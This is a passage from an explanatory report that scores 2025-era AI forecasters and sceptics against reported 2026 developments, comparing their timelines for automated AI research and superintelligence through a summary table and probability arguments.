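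The group's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Whether that holds is a political question, and forecasters have a worse record on those. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up while most of the political and cultural ones failed. Similarly, *AI 2027*'s early-2026 chapter on coding automation was close, but the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects in mid-2026, as it does in the scenario. The *AI 2027* authors count public attention to AI as their biggest quantitative error, and the AI Digest volunteers also overestimated public concern.

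### The sceptics by the same test

The table covers the main sceptics of 2025 and, for comparison, the AI Futures Project's two longest-serving forecasters in this account.

| | Claims that have held | Claims that failed or that they dropped | View in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Models that learn little on the job cannot replace most workers | Missing learning ability will hold back the automation of AI research | Superintelligence by 2030 |
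| Marcus | General agents would be unreliable in 2025 | Rapid progress in maths was "pure fantasy" | Executives who announce AGI offer no evidence or definition |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Effects on the economy come slowly | Most valuable skills improve only as fast as people use them, at least for maths and coding | Capabilities will rise quickly and effects slowly, unless AI starts to improve itself |
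| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Coding automation would advance quickly in early 2026 | AI would speed up research less than they first thought, if METR is right | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

Patel has changed his timeline most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases the change on METR's report, figures from the companies and the results in mathematics. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 of them a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August,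 up from under 1% in February.

Patel (2026) has not changed his mind about the agents of 2025. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot be his video editor. He has changed his view of AI research, which he now thinks resembles mathematics because a computer can check whether a new training method makes a model better. Mathematicians mainly value proofs for the theories they lead to, but an AI company is happy with any method that works. He expects automated researchers to make models more general within a year, which would then let them do ordinary jobs.

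The weak point is whether anyone can define "better" in a way a program can check. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, says that turning vague goals into measures that models can't game is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did. The study also found that the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answers Wu for pre-training but less well for office work. Epoch's test, in which agents achieved only 15% of the gains of a human-invented training method, also suggests that a measurable goal is not enough. The spending and "leads"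 figures describe how much the companies use AI, and are weak evidence of what that use produces.

Marcus's accuracy varied with the kind of work. His January 2025 prediction described general agents well, but coding was a much larger exception than "very narrow" uses would suggest. His worst miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress of 2026, and that Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Others also doubted it, including Todd, who had put the chance of a solution to such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Marcus's September 2026 reply to Jensen Huang contains no new prediction that can be scored.

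Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to score, because their theory allows for rapid progress in capabilities. Flat GDP and employment effects are consistent with it, but also with the forecasts of people who expect superintelligence by 2030. Their more specific claim was that most valuable skills are more like driving than chess. Maths and well-specified coding proved closer to chess. Their view on other work is untested, though the general agents' slow progress mildly supports it. Narayanan's exception for self-improving AI does give the framework a way to be proved wrong.

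Erdil has stayed further from the optimists than Patel has. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If no such explosion happens before 2029, that would be modest evidence for Erdil, because his forecast makes that outcome at least 1.6 times as probable as Kokotajlo's does (0.8 against less than 0.5). An explosion would favor Kokotajlo, whose forecast makes it at least 2.5 times as probable as Erdil's does.

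Their predictions for 2027 are easier to tell apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online video game shop, and can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
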